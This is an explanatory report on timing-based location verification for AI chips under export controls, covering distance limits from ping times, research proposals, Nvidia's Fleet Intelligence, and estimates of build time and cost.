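IAPS applied the formula to two hypothetical chips, using average ping times between real data centers. In the first case, a Japanese company buys a chip and installs it in central Tokyo. In the second, the company resells the chip to a restricted Chinese firm, which installs it in Shanghai. The nearest landmark in both cases is in Osaka.

The Tokyo chip has a one-way signal time of 4.665 milliseconds, so it must be within 933 km of Osaka (4.665 ms × 200 km per ms). This limit is more than twice the true distance of about 400 km, but it still rules out China. The nearest Chinese territory, where China, Russia and North Korea meet, is about 960 km from Osaka. Part of North Korea is within the limit, but IAPS considered a chip there extremely unlikely because the country has so little connection to the global internet.

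The margin is narrower than IAPS's account suggests. If the message had taken about 0.15 milliseconds longer each way, the circle would have reached China and the company's chip would have failed the check.

The Shanghai chip has a one-way time of 24.24 milliseconds, which limits its distance to 4,848 km. A circle of that radius contains most of China but also all of Japan, and a chip in Tokyo with a poor connection could reply just as slowly. The result therefore doesn't prove that the chip is in China, but IAPS considered the possibility reason enough to investigate.

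A better connection would help the Chinese firm only to a limited extent. Shanghai is about 1,360 km from Osaka, so a message over fiber takes at least 6.8 milliseconds each way. The firm could never get the distance limit below about 1,360 km, so the circle would always include Shanghai.

This formula assumes that the message travels through fiber. Radio and laser links carry signals through air or space at close to 300 km per millisecond, so a chip using one could be up to 50% farther away than the formula allows. IAPS considered a version of the limit that holds for any technology, *D* = 300 × *T*.

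| Chip | One-way time | Limit at fiber speed | Limit at vacuum speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokyo | 4.665 ms | 933 km (China ruled out) | 1,400 km (China possible) |
| Shanghai | 24.24 ms | 4,848 km (China possible) | 7,272 km (China possible) |

Under the stricter assumption, the Tokyo chip could be anywhere within about 1,400 km of Osaka. That area includes Shanghai, so the check can no longer clear the chip, even though the Japanese company has done nothing wrong. To pass, the chip would need a one-way time below 3.2 milliseconds, which would require a fiber route between Tokyo and Osaka shorter than 640 km, even if nothing else slowed the message.

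The simplest remedy is a closer landmark. IAPS assumed for the exercise that there was no landmark in Tokyo. A landmark in the same city as the chip might get a reply with a one-way travel time of 1 millisecond, which would put the chip within 300 km even if the signal travelled at the speed of light in a vacuum.

### Clearing a chip and finding a chip

IAPS distinguished between two kinds of location verification, finding a chip whose location is unknown and showing that a chip is outside a forbidden country. The second is much easier because a single fast reply from the chip can be enough. For example, the verifier does not need to know whether the chip is in Tokyo or Nagoya, as long as it cannot be in China.

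A landmark can show that a chip is outside a forbidden territory only if the landmark is closer to the chip than to the territory. Otherwise, even a reply with no delay beyond the signal's travel time leaves some of the territory inside the circle of possible locations. This condition is easy to meet in South America or Australia, where IAPS thought several landmarks per continent would be enough. It is harder to meet near a border. IAPS puts Gdansk, in Poland, about 100 km from the Russian city of Kaliningrad. To show that a chip was not in Kaliningrad, a landmark in Gdansk would need a one-way time of less than half a millisecond. For Seoul and the Chinese city of Qingdao, about 600 km apart, the limit is 3 milliseconds.

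To find a chip whose location is unknown, the verifier usually has to estimate where it is, not just set upper limits on its distance. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a method in which the verifier uses past measurements to work out how likely each delay would be from each place, then picks the place that best fits the delays at all the landmarks. This can give a much smaller area than a set of overlapping circles. But an estimate can be wrong in either direction, so a smuggled chip might appear to be in a permitted country. That error cannot occur with an upper limit if the signals traveled no faster than the assumed speed.

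The system CSET recommends falls between the two tasks. A single organization would record where each chip is supposed to be and check whether it is there, even after the chip changed hands. This would catch a chip that had moved from Malaysia to Indonesia, which a check that only rules out China would miss.

### How often honest chips would fail

IAPS warned that the vacuum-speed limit would often fail to confirm the location of chips that were where they should be, "perhaps even in more than 50% of cases." It based this on moderate experimentation with real ping times, so the figure is more an informed impression than a measured rate. The Tokyo example shows how this happens with two large, well-connected cities.

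No later study appears to have measured how often AI chips fail the timing check when their reported location is true. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version of the check has worked on H100 chips, but they give no error rate. The working prototype gives some support to IAPS's claim that the H100 can take part in a timed check.

The IAPS follow-up proposed a way to reduce failures. The landmarks would regularly ping one another to measure how delay relates to distance in their region. For each delay, they would then set a distance limit larger than about 95% of the distances observed at that delay. Real networks are slower than straight fiber, so these limits would usually produce smaller circles and clear more honest chips.

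However, a calibrated limit is less certain than a physical one. In about 5% of the measurements between landmarks, the other server would be farther away than the calibrated limit allowed. The check could therefore sometimes clear a chip that was across a border. Using several landmarks should make this less common, but the follow-up gives no figure for the remaining risk.

Repeating the check helps when a slow reply has a temporary cause, such as congestion, but not when a data center's internet provider always sends traffic by an indirect route. These failures would also come in groups, because chips in the same building usually share its connections. A poorly connected site with 10,000 chips could produce 10,000 failures from a single cause. These would be fairly easy to resolve, since one nearby landmark or one inspection might clear them all.

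These are all errors that occur when the operator is honest. An operator who wants to deceive the verifier can also manipulate the timing.

### What Nvidia's servers could establish

The design Reuters described uses the same principle as the IAPS proposal but different servers. IAPS proposed landmark servers spread around the world, with more near restricted countries. A later version of the Reuters story, The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025), refers only to servers run by Nvidia. Nvidia has not published their locations, which determine what a timing measurement can prove.

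Suppose Nvidia used a server in San Francisco to time replies from a customer's chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 13,600 km away. All of China is closer to San Francisco than Kuala Lumpur is, so no reply from that chip, however fast, could rule out China. Nvidia could compare the delay with typical delays from Malaysia and from China, but the result would be a less reliable best guess.

The Nvidia official's comparison with other internet-based services suggests that the company had such a guess in mind. This kind of guess would be accurate enough for a dashboard, but it offers less protection against an owner with a reason to lie.

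The Star also reported that Nvidia said the data sent to its servers is "read only," meaning the servers cannot write data back to the chip. Taken literally, this would rule out IAPS's design, in which a server sends the chip a fresh number to sign. Nvidia was responding to fears of remote control and may not have meant to exclude a harmless challenge like this. Still, the statement is consistent with the product's documentation, which describes no timed challenge.

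### How precise the check can be

IAPS's range of 10 to 1,000 km was a forecast for the timing method in general. In its follow-up, IAPS judged that export enforcement needs precision of tens to low hundreds of kilometers, and cited two studies of internet servers as evidence that timing can achieve this. In a 2022 study, Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz used 80 landmarks to locate machines in Europe to within about 100 km. In 2024, Peiyao Sheng and colleagues reached similar precision in the United States with 450 landmarks.

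Neither study tested AI chips in data centers. The 100 km figure is a median error, so half of the estimates were worse. It isn't enough to calculate what share of chips in permitted locations would wrongly fail the check, because that depends on how far each chip is from a border. An error of 100 km hardly matters for a chip in Sydney, but it could place a chip in Gdansk in Russia.

CSET's 2026 figure for the precision of location checks is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which took it from a Tech Times account of CSET's work. At that precision, a check could not reliably tell neighboring data centers apart. It might confuse Singapore with Johor Bahru, the Malaysian city across a narrow strait, but it would not confuse either with China.

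The CSET figure is about three times IAPS's best case of 10 km and well within its overall range. It only mildly supports the forecast, because CSET was assessing a system that nobody has yet built at scale. Nvidia has published no accuracy figure for Fleet Intelligence, and the official compared it with other internet services without giving a measurement. IAPS acknowledged in its follow-up that accuracy in permitted countries still "requires empirical validation," and no public test on AI chips appears to have provided it.

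## How long the check was expected to take to build

Researchers' estimates of how long a location check would take to build ranged from no time at all to eight years, mostly because they had different opponents in mind. A chipmaker could catch careless smugglers by adding software to chips it has already sold. It would have to design new hardware for the check to withstand a government that can take chips apart in a laboratory.

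### Estimates for a software check

In their 2024 paper for IAPS, Asher Brass and Onni Aarne thought chipmakers could add a software-only check "in the near future", but they didn't say how many months it would take. They thought a check that shows only that a chip is outside a restricted country was probably worth adding as soon as possible. A system that could find any chip anywhere still had several unsolved problems.

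Even for the narrower version, Brass and Aarne did not settle who would run the checks, whether any laws stood in the way, or which keys and protocols the chips and landmark servers would use to identify each other. They expected buying and installing the landmark servers to be the most complicated part, although a few dozen would probably cover the world. Several of these are decisions for a government or a company, so faster engineering would not speed them up.

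The unsigned follow-up from IAPS, which drew on interviews with seven professors, concluded that AI chips could use existing protocols "without extensive new development." Other researchers had developed these protocols to check where cloud companies store their customers' data. The chipmaker would let its chips sign replies, the operator of the system would rent and calibrate the landmarks, and the chips' owners would open their firewalls. All three could work at the same time, so the work would take as long as the slowest of them needed.

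In December 2024, CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* listed country-level location verification among the mechanisms that were "implementable immediately." Tim Fist, Tao Burga and Vivek Chilukuri, who wrote the paper, thought the core function might come from a tool Nvidia was already offering to early users, which let applications check that an H100 had not been compromised. But they also warned that the H100's security could not stop an attacker with physical access to the chip. Smugglers have that access, so a skilled one could break the check that the paper described as immediately implementable.

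The most precise short estimate is in a draft regulation. Burga's 2025 proposal for the Institute for Progress, *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, suggested that BIS certify chips with good security features. A buyer in a country with a high smuggling risk could import up to 1,700 H100-equivalents a year without a license if the chips were certified, but only 200 if they were not. Location verification would count toward certification starting 60 days after BIS published the rule, and features that throttle a misused chip would count starting ten months after publication.

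Burga's 60 days marked the start of a voluntary scheme, so a chipmaker that needed longer would have lost some sales without breaking any rule. The draft was stricter than the other short estimates in requiring the features to resist tampering, or at least show evidence of it, and it gave chipmakers no extra time for that.

Transformer reported a later IAPS estimate that implementing the check could take "as little as six months." This was a best case, so a project that took a year would not contradict it. The article did not give an upper limit or the assumptions behind the estimate.

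James Petrie, a chip security specialist at the Future of Life Institute, gave the simplest argument for a short schedule in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). Nvidia would only have to issue a firmware update, Petrie argued, because its chips already have communication hardware and, according to Nvidia's public documents, a secret key. Petrie, who had been a firmware engineer at Intel, did not think this would be much work, but had not seen Nvidia's code.

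In a later IAPS report, Avellar and Grunewald described timed replies as a method that could be put in place in about a year. They were referring to conditions in July 2026, two months after Fleet Intelligence became generally available, so this was not a forecast of its release. They also used one year as the cutoff for every measure in the report, including inspections and background checks on buyers, rather than setting a separate schedule for the timed check.

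### Estimates for a check that resists tampering

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips*, published on January 8, 2024, covered a wider set of mechanisms. In it, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed putting a hardened security module on every high-performance data center chip. The module would stop the chip from working unless it had approved firmware and, where the rules required one, a current operating license. The chip could also prove facts about itself to outsiders, potentially including its location.

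They estimated that leading chip companies would need at least 18 months of "involved technical effort," and up to four years, to achieve adequate hardware security. They expected developing and deploying the mechanisms as a whole to take months at best, and most likely years.

The authors also divided the work into stages, according to how hard an opponent would try to defeat the check. A minimally adversarial opponent spends little on attacks and badly wants to avoid detection. A covertly adversarial one will spend substantial sums but still wants to avoid detection. An openly adversarial one will spend heavily and does not care about being detected. Brass and Aarne adopted the same categories and gave American technology companies, international shell companies and rogue states as examples.

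*Can Hardware Save Us from Software*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, matches the categories to CNAS's stages and gives times for the first and last.

| Opponent | Protection | Estimated development time |
|---|---|---|
| Minimally adversarial | Firmware update using existing security features | Months |
| Covertly adversarial | Chips that show evidence of tampering, plus occasional inspections | Probably 18 months to 4 years |
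| Openly adversarial | Chips that prevent tampering | 4 to 8 years |

The middle figure is an inference. CNAS's summary gives 18 months to four years for tamper evidence and tamper-proofing together, while the post gives four to eight years for full tamper-proofing. Both ranges can be correct if the shorter one is for a good but incomplete defense.

A shell company in Malaysia that resells chips to China belongs in the middle row. The short estimates were mostly for the protection in the top row, which is weaker than CNAS thought export enforcement would eventually need. Brass and Aarne accepted this limitation and compared an imperfect check to a spam filter, which is worth having even though skilled senders get past it. They expected the check to deter most covert smugglers too, because keeping up a consistent false location is hard.

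In a January 2024 RAND working paper on hardware-enabled governance, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues examined which technical features might justify exempting a chip from export controls. One idea was to limit how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, which would make it less useful for training large AI models. This limit would apply wherever the chip is, so the paper does not forecast how long a location check would take to build.

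Treaties would need even stronger protection, because each government would have to trust equipment inside the other's data centers. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) estimated that countries could verify rules on AI development in data centers "within a few years if serious efforts are made." One version of its plan involved installing special verification hardware and building a data center that both sides had checked, neither of which is part of Nvidia's software.

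### The case for a longer schedule

In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association, TechNet and other trade groups wrote to the House Foreign Affairs Committee about the Chip Security Act. As Transformer reported, they asked for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before Congress legislated.

CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, answered the trade groups in *The Chip Security Act*. It summarized their position as a call for years of further review of an untested technology. "Years" is the fund's paraphrase, but it did quote the trade groups' demand, made in their letter, that the technology be "validated at a global deployment scale." It objected that the industry was opposing deployment and then citing the lack of deployment as a reason to wait.

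This objection is fair, but the trade groups also had a point, because a test on a few chips cannot show how often honest owners around the world would fail the check. Nobody has published that rate. The obvious compromise is to deploy the check without penalties, measure the failures and enforce it later. That would take longer than writing the software, but probably not years.

The original Chip Security Act bill allowed 180 days for the first requirement. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a redlined version dated July 15, changed this to one year.

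Other critics argued that 180 days was unrealistic because major changes to a chip's architecture take two to three years. Two to three years is a reasonable figure for a new chip, but it applies to a location check only if the check needs new circuits.

### Why new circuits take longer than software

Engineers add a software feature by writing it, testing it and sending it to machines that are already running, and they can correct mistakes the same way. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence had reached version 1.9 within seven months of general release, according to its release notes. Firmware updates need more care because a faulty one can leave a chip unable to start, but the manufacturer can still send them to existing chips.

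Engineers have to design a new circuit, simulate it and fit it into the chip's layout. A factory then makes the masks used to print the layout onto silicon and produces test chips. If the tests reveal a serious flaw, the engineers may have to change the design and order new masks, which can add months.

New circuits also have to wait for the next chip. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* notes that Nvidia introduces a new data center architecture about every one to two years. A security feature that is ready even a few weeks after engineers finalize one design has to wait for a later one.

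The new chips then have to replace the old ones. The post's author guessed that this would take three to five years in major data centers. The author added that to CNAS's estimate of four to eight years, less about a year for progress since 2024, for a total of 6 to 12 years from early 2026 for tamper-proof chips. These are rough guesses that assume substantial funding and cooperative chipmakers. The long wait makes software attractive for catching smugglers now, since it can cover chips that companies have already installed.

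Some location features need more than a simple update but less than a full redesign. A check that only reports a chip's location can rely on the landmark's clock, but a chip that disables itself outside a permitted country may need its own trustworthy clock to measure the time since it last passed a check. AI Frontiers reported that securing this kind of "geofencing" might take more extensive technical updates.

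Petrie and the critics were therefore mostly describing different products. Nvidia's Blackwell chips can already sign evidence of their identity, so a basic check does not require a chip redesign. But the signing key's security depends on the chip's physical defenses, which Nvidia could not strengthen with a software update.

### Working prototypes on the H100

By 2025 someone had run the timed check on H100 chips. Transformer described a successful demonstration that used Google Cloud Run, a service that runs customers' programs on Google's servers. CAIS Action Fund referred to "working prototypes" on the H100, and Avellar and Grunewald later mentioned a rudimentary version. All three may have been describing the same project, but none named the builders.

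The demonstration showed that an H100 could take part in a timed exchange without new circuits, and that the builders could rent landmark servers instead of setting up their own. Renting would remove much of the delay that Brass and Aarne expected from buying and installing equipment.

The published accounts do not give the number of chips, the distances or the error rate, or mention any attempt to cheat. The prototype is good evidence that a small team could build a basic check, but it does not show how long Nvidia would need to support the same feature for thousands of customers with different networks and security rules. The prototype supports the top row of CNAS's stages but has no bearing on the other two.

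### From proposal to release

Nvidia's product came more than two years after the first of these proposals. The intervals below end on May 13, 2026, the date of its general release.

| Date | Event | Time before general release |
|---|---|---|
| January 8, 2024 | CNAS publishes its staged plan | 28 months |
| Between January and December 2024 | IAPS publishes its location paper | 17 to 28 months |
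| December 11, 2024 | CNAS calls a country-level check implementable immediately | 17 months |
| May 9, 2025 | Senator Cotton introduces the Chip Security Act | 12 months |
| Months before December 2025 | Nvidia demonstrates its software privately | More than 5 months |
| December 10, 2025 | Reuters reports the software | 5 months |
| May 13, 2026 | Fleet Intelligence becomes generally available | None |

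Nvidia's software became public between 12 and 23 months after IAPS proposed a check of this kind, and customers could get the finished product five months after that. The range reflects when the IAPS paper could have appeared, since Brass and Aarne cited CNAS's January report in it and CNAS cited it on December 11.

These intervals don't measure how long the engineering took. Nvidia has not published when it started, how many engineers it assigned or when it had a working version. The 17 to 28 months after the IAPS paper may include a long period when nobody at Nvidia was working on location. Or Nvidia may have started before the paper came out, since the official who spoke to Reuters said the company had built the software to track computing performance.

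One weak clue to the start date is that by May 19, 2025, according to AI Frontiers, Nvidia had acknowledged that it would be technically feasible to develop a system for sending limited telemetry, including location. This wording suggests that the company had not finished such a system. If it began the location feature around then, it had something to demonstrate in less than seven months, close to the six-month estimate. But Nvidia could also have described the system as feasible when work on it was already well under way.

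The five months between the Reuters report and the release are also an unreliable measure of how long the check took to build. Reuters reported that Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately "in recent months," so a working version existed before December 10. After that, the company still had to test the service with customers, write documentation and prepare its source code for publication. It could also have been fixing serious problems or waiting for a convenient launch date.

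The December and May versions may also have differed, since Nvidia's documentation describes no timed check. If Nvidia left out or simplified the timed check, the release date shows when a monitoring service was ready, and the date for a full location check is still unknown.

### How the estimates fared

IAPS's "near future" forecast was partly right. Nvidia had software to demonstrate within two years of the paper, and according to Reuters it used timing, as IAPS had proposed. But the documented product does not include the signed, timed exchange with landmark servers. The forecast was also easy to meet because IAPS never specified a timeframe for "near future".

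CNAS's claim that a country-level check could be implemented immediately also partly held. The H100 prototype supports the claim that existing chips were capable of it. But no chipmaker has released a check that reliably distinguishes one country from another, and it is unclear whether the 17 months before Nvidia's release reflect difficulty or lack of interest.

The six-month estimate is untested because Nvidia's start date is not public. Burga's 60-day estimate is also untested because BIS did not publish the rule that would have started the period. Petrie's judgment that the work would be small is plausible because much of Fleet Intelligence came from existing parts, but nobody outside Nvidia knows how much labor the rest required.

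The two-to-three-year objection did not hold for a basic location check. An H100 took part in a timed exchange without a redesign, and Nvidia added signed proof of identity to its monitoring service without changing its chips. The estimate may still be right for features that need new circuits.

It is harder to judge whether the trade groups were right. The process they asked for may have taken years, and nothing since has shown that it could be done faster. Nvidia released Fleet Intelligence about ten months after their letter, but customers can decline to use its cloud service, and no law imposes a penalty when a chip appears to be in the wrong place. The worldwide trial of location accuracy that the groups wanted has not happened.

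CNAS's longer estimates are untested, and Fleet Intelligence could not have tested them because it does not make a chip harder to open or show whether someone has tried. CNAS also assumed that leading chip companies would do the work, but *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* found that, as of early 2026, they had not been leading the efforts on tamper evidence and tamper-proofing. Even if they had begun on the day CNAS published its report, the 18-month-to-four-year range would not end until January 2028, and the range for fully tamper-proof chips would not end until January 2032.

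Such hardware can be slow to develop without a chipmaker, as one independent attempt shows. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would put a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to monitor the data entering and leaving an AI chip. The projects developing them received about $4 million in November 2024 and demonstrated an early prototype that month. *Can Hardware Save Us from Software* reported that by early 2026 flexHEGs were still not ready to deploy and no projects were active.

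## What the check was expected to cost

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a software-only timing check would likely cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. By 2026, IAPS researchers were estimating up to $12.5 million a year for the servers alone, and CSET called the cost of location verification "feasible but non-trivial." Much of the gap comes from differences in which costs each group included.

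### The arithmetic behind $1 million

IAPS gave its inputs in a footnote and called them "extremely tentative back-of-the-napkin calculations." Each landmark server would cost $1,500 to $3,000 to set up, then $2,000 to $6,500 a year in data center fees and maintenance. These prices are for off-the-shelf machines, because a landmark does little more than check signatures and calculate distances. IAPS thought the world would need "several dozen" landmarks at most.

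The total cost is:

*C* = *N* × (*S* + *A* × *Y*)

The total cost is *N* × (*S* + *A* × *Y*), where *N* is the number of servers, *S* the setup cost of each, *A* its annual cost and *Y* the number of years. For 36 servers over three years, the low total is 36 × ($1,500 + $2,000 × 3), or $270,000. The high total is 36 × ($3,000 + $6,500 × 3), or $810,000. IAPS did not specify how many dozen servers or how many years, and the total depends heavily on both.

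| Servers | Years | Low total | High total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3 | $180,000 | $540,000 |
| 36 | 3 | $270,000 | $810,000 |
| 48 | 3 | $360,000 | $1,080,000 |
| 36 | 5 | $414,000 | $1,278,000 |
| 48 | 5 | $552,000 | $1,704,000 |

The headline estimate of under $1 million holds for 36 servers over three years. At the highest prices, their total cost would pass $1 million in the fourth year. For 48 servers over five years, even the midpoint of the cost range is about $1.1 million.

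Thirty-six servers also seems low for the coverage IAPS described. IAPS wanted several landmarks each for North America, South America, Africa, Australia and Western Europe. If "several" means four, those regions would use 20 servers, leaving 16 for East Asia, Eastern Europe and parts of Southeast Asia, where IAPS thought one landmark could cover only a major city or a small region. IAPS noted that the operator could skip places unlikely to have large groups of AI chips, but 48 servers still seems the safer assumption.

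Neither number includes spare servers. If Tokyo's only landmark failed, chips there would have to use a more distant one and might fail the check. Doubling the 36 servers would raise the three-year total to between $540,000 and $1.62 million.

IAPS estimated that 36 landmark servers would cost $54,000 to $108,000 to set up and $216,000 to $702,000 to run for three years, yet it expected buying and installing them to be the most expensive part of the project. The unsigned IAPS follow-up recommended renting servers from cloud providers to cut costs. Renting would avoid the setup cost, which is only 13% to 20% of the three-year total. It would save more than that only if the rent were lower than the data center fees for a purchased server.

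### What the estimate leaves out

The footnote prices servers and nothing else. IAPS listed several other things that a working system would need, without estimating their cost:

- The chipmaker would have to write and test firmware that lets each chip answer a challenge, along with software to communicate with the landmarks.
- Someone would have to write the landmarks' own software, which authenticates chips and calculates distances.
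- Security specialists would have to harden the servers against takeover. The annual fee might cover some physical protection, such as a locked cage around the rack.

The system would also need staff to recalibrate the landmarks as networks changed, help customers whose firewalls blocked the pings, and decide which results were suspicious. At CBO's average of $240,000 a year for BIS staff, one employee would cost $720,000 over three years, nearly as much as all 36 servers at their highest price.

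Investigating alerts could cost even more. Avellar and Grunewald wrote that verification should be paired with follow-up investigations, because a failed check is only grounds for suspicion. The most useful cost figures for follow-up visits come from a separate proposal for routine inspections by private auditors, Grunewald's *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*. Grunewald estimated that about 70 inspections a month for every million AI chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a randomly chosen chip within six months. Auditors would have to visit larger sites more often. The inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year, or 0.005% of the chips' purchase value, which implies a price of $50,000 per chip.

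Seventy inspections a month is 840 a year, so each would cost about $3,000. That seems low for sending a trained inspector to a data center, possibly abroad, to count servers and examine a sample. A firm with local offices might manage it. Grunewald considered the total an upper bound because auditors would have an incentive to find cheaper methods.

BIS would have to supervise the auditors, which Grunewald thought would take the equivalent of 6 to 14 full-time staff. At CBO's average cost per employee, these staff would cost $1.4 million to $3.4 million a year, so supervision could cost as much as the inspections. BIS could not easily do the inspections itself. It conducts about 1,500 end-use checks a year for all controlled goods and has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia.

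Investigating false alarms could cost more than running the timing network itself. Suppose a timing system covers 1,000 data centers and 100 of them fail the check in a year for innocent reasons, such as an indirect internet route. At $3,000 a visit, clearing them would cost $300,000, while running IAPS's 36 landmarks for that year would cost at most $234,000. The 10% failure rate is only an example, since nobody has published a real one.

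Having owners send suspicious chips to a US embassy might cost less. Avellar and Grunewald argued that this would not burden data centers much, because they already swap out broken chips. In one study they cited, operators replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 A100 and H100 GPUs a year. But the embassies would need secure storage and staff trained to recognize fakes, which Avellar and Grunewald called "a meaningful administrative investment." They suggested starting with only a few high-risk places, such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

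### The later estimate from IAPS

In their 2026 report, Avellar and Grunewald estimated that a timing system would cost under $1 million for firmware development, plus $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for landmark servers. The annual range matches an earlier IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each.

The later network has about 2 to 14 times as many servers as one with three or four dozen, and each server costs about 4 to 12 times as much to run as at the 2024 prices. At those earlier prices, 100 servers would cost $200,000 to $650,000 a year to run, well below $2.5 million.

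The larger number of servers probably reflects a harder task. The several dozen landmarks in the 2024 estimate were for showing that a chip is outside a restricted country, while AI Frontiers reported that fewer than 500 could locate devices accurately around the world. It also reported that a network concentrated around countries of concern could be smaller and cheaper. One of the studies behind such figures used 450 landmarks in the United States alone, but a system for catching chips smuggled to China doesn't need that kind of precision within the United States.

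The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, described an even smaller system, in which a chip pings "a dozen or more" landmarks, as "low-cost." Twelve landmark servers would cost $90,000 to $270,000 over three years at the 2024 prices. But a dozen landmarks might be enough to locate one chip and still leave most of the world uncovered, because chips in Warsaw and Kuala Lumpur need different landmarks nearby.

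The higher price per server is harder to explain. Staff, better security and faster connections could account for it, but Avellar and Grunewald do not break the figure down. They cite the 2024 IAPS paper for their costs, although its cost passages give different numbers. Their firmware figure is also suspiciously close to the 2024 paper's headline estimate, which was for setting up and maintaining the whole system. They may have made a new estimate of the engineering work or relabelled the old total.

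At CBO's rate for BIS staff, $1 million would pay one person for about four years, or less time at the salaries Nvidia probably pays. That could be enough for a firmware update that reuses existing security features, but it would leave little for testing the update on several generations of chips and supporting it for years.

Whether these sums are large depends on who pays. Avellar and Grunewald assigned the cost of both the firmware and the landmarks to the chipmakers, and judged it low relative to their profit margins. At $50,000 per chip, $12.5 million is the price of 250 chips. For BIS, that sum would be almost 3% of the $450 million that the Trump administration requested for the agency's 2027 budget.

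### What CSET compared

In all of CSET's simulations, timed checks found at least as many diverted chips per dollar as physical inspections. For each scenario, the researchers modeled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips it could be expected to find, Feldgoise told Tavenner.

The system CSET recommended has several parts that the 2024 IAPS total did not include.

| Part of the system | In IAPS's 2024 total | In CSET's recommendation |
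|---|---|---|
| Landmark servers | Yes | Yes |
| Servers for reporting results | Not priced separately | Yes |
| Independent operator certified by BIS | No | Yes |
| One body responsible for knowing where each chip should be | No | Yes |
| Physical inspections to investigate leads | No | Yes |
| Trial period in which companies test their own methods | No | Yes |

Several of these parts require ongoing work by people. An independent operator would need its own staff and security, and BIS would have to certify it. The body that tracks intended locations would have to update its records whenever a chip changed hands. The trial period might require paying for several systems at once, because CSET wanted companies to develop and test different methods before BIS decided whether to require one.

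"Feasible but non-trivial" is consistent with IAPS's figure, because a few dozen servers could cost under $1 million while the organization around them costs many times more. The estimate would mislead only a reader who missed the footnote and took it as the price of an enforcement program.

CSET's ranking is harder to reconcile with Grunewald's inspection costs. Grunewald estimated that inspecting one million chips would cost $2.5 million a year. The later IAPS estimate for a landmark network ranged from $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But inspection costs grow with the number of chips, whereas one network can serve many more chips at little extra cost. At Grunewald's rate, inspecting five million chips would cost as much as the most expensive network. CSET also concluded that timed checks scale better as more chips are deployed.

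The timed check could also be faster, flagging a chip within days of it coming online in the wrong country, while Grunewald's inspections could take six months. Timed checks could therefore find more chips per dollar even where the network costs more than the inspections. If a visit costs more than $3,000, inspections would compare less well than they do in Grunewald's figures.

CSET compared the timed check with physical inspections, not with every other use of the money, such as hiring more investigators. The check could therefore do better than inspections and still not be worth buying. CSET's researchers thought it had real benefits, but that serious shortcomings limited its net value and had received too little attention.

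### Why software is cheaper than a new part

Other methods add something to every chip, which raises the cost of each one. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* gives an example from the German chipmaker Infineon, where Erik Wood works on product security. In 2020 Wood studied what it would take to build in location tracking by programming and testing chips in isolated secure rooms. He found that this would raise the price of a $2 microcontroller, a small chip that controls a simple device, to $5. The rooms cost more to use, and Infineon would have had to guarantee enough orders to keep them busy.

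Infineon decided against it and instead relied on a factory-installed cryptographic key that proves a chip is genuine. Nvidia's GPUs already have a key of this kind.

An extra $3 would hardly matter on a $50,000 GPU, though it would add up to $3 million across a million chips. Radio-based tracking could cost much more. Mike Borza of the chip design company Synopsys told Semiconductor Engineering that it would bring "huge costs," partly because someone would have to map wireless devices and keep the map current. In the same article, Burga called location verification "a low-lift intervention" compared with other ways to secure chips that need more research. That fairly describes the engineering but leaves out the work of following up alerts.

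### Nvidia's price and Nvidia's cost

Fleet Intelligence is free to customers, but Nvidia pays engineers to write and update the agent. It also pays to run the cloud service, store customers' data and answer their questions. The company does not appear to have published any of these costs.

Customers also have costs, because their administrators have to install the agent, enroll each machine and keep the software up to date. A company that wanted the monitoring anyway would see this work as part of what a useful tool costs, while a foreign neocloud that enrolls only because Nvidia requires it would see it as a compliance cost.

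Nvidia also has reasons unrelated to smuggling to give the service away. The service can make expensive GPUs more reliable, and customers' fault data should help Nvidia predict failures. Nvidia would probably offer it for free even if it had no value for export enforcement.

As The Decoder noted, Nvidia officially marketed the location feature as a fleet management tool. Combining the location check with fleet management reduces its added cost, because a monitoring service already needs an agent on each server, a secure connection and a cloud service to receive the data. Nvidia had also already built its attestation service for confidential computing. If the company estimates location from delays on connections that the agent already makes, the extra cost could be little more than the time to write and maintain the analysis.

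Suppose, for illustration, that the monitoring service costs $10 million a year and the location feature adds $500,000. Nvidia wanted the monitoring anyway, so the location check costs it only the extra $500,000. A chipmaker that had to build an equivalent monitoring service to satisfy a law would pay $10.5 million. A lawmaker who assumed that every chipmaker could comply for $500,000 would badly underestimate the cost for those without such a service.

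Sharing the software would save less on the stronger check that IAPS proposed. Nvidia could use its existing agent to carry a challenge to the GPU, so it wouldn't have to pay to distribute a second program. But Nvidia would still need landmarks near customers' chips and possibly new firmware, and someone would have to investigate failed checks.

The cost per chip also depends on how many chips are covered. Voltgrid News reported that Fleet Intelligence covers 100,000 GPUs. If Nvidia added the landmark network in the later IAPS estimate, the network would cost $25 to $125 a year for each of those GPUs, or $2.50 to $12.50 each if a million were enrolled. Even $125 a year is 0.25% of the price of a $50,000 chip.

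### How the cost forecasts fared

IAPS's $1 million forecast is untested, because nobody is known to have kept a worldwide network of landmarks for AI chips running for several years. Nvidia's documentation describes no such network. Even if Nvidia published its spending on Fleet Intelligence, the figure would not test the forecast, because Fleet Intelligence is a different product.

IAPS was partly right about why the check would be cheap, since neither Fleet Intelligence nor the H100 prototype needed new hardware on the chip. Its broader description of the check as "relatively cheap" is plausible but unconfirmed. Every published estimate is low compared with the value of the chips, but nobody has yet paid the full cost.

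Events have not contradicted any of the cost estimates. The only claim that fails is contradicted by IAPS's own figures, which show that running the landmarks costs more than buying them.

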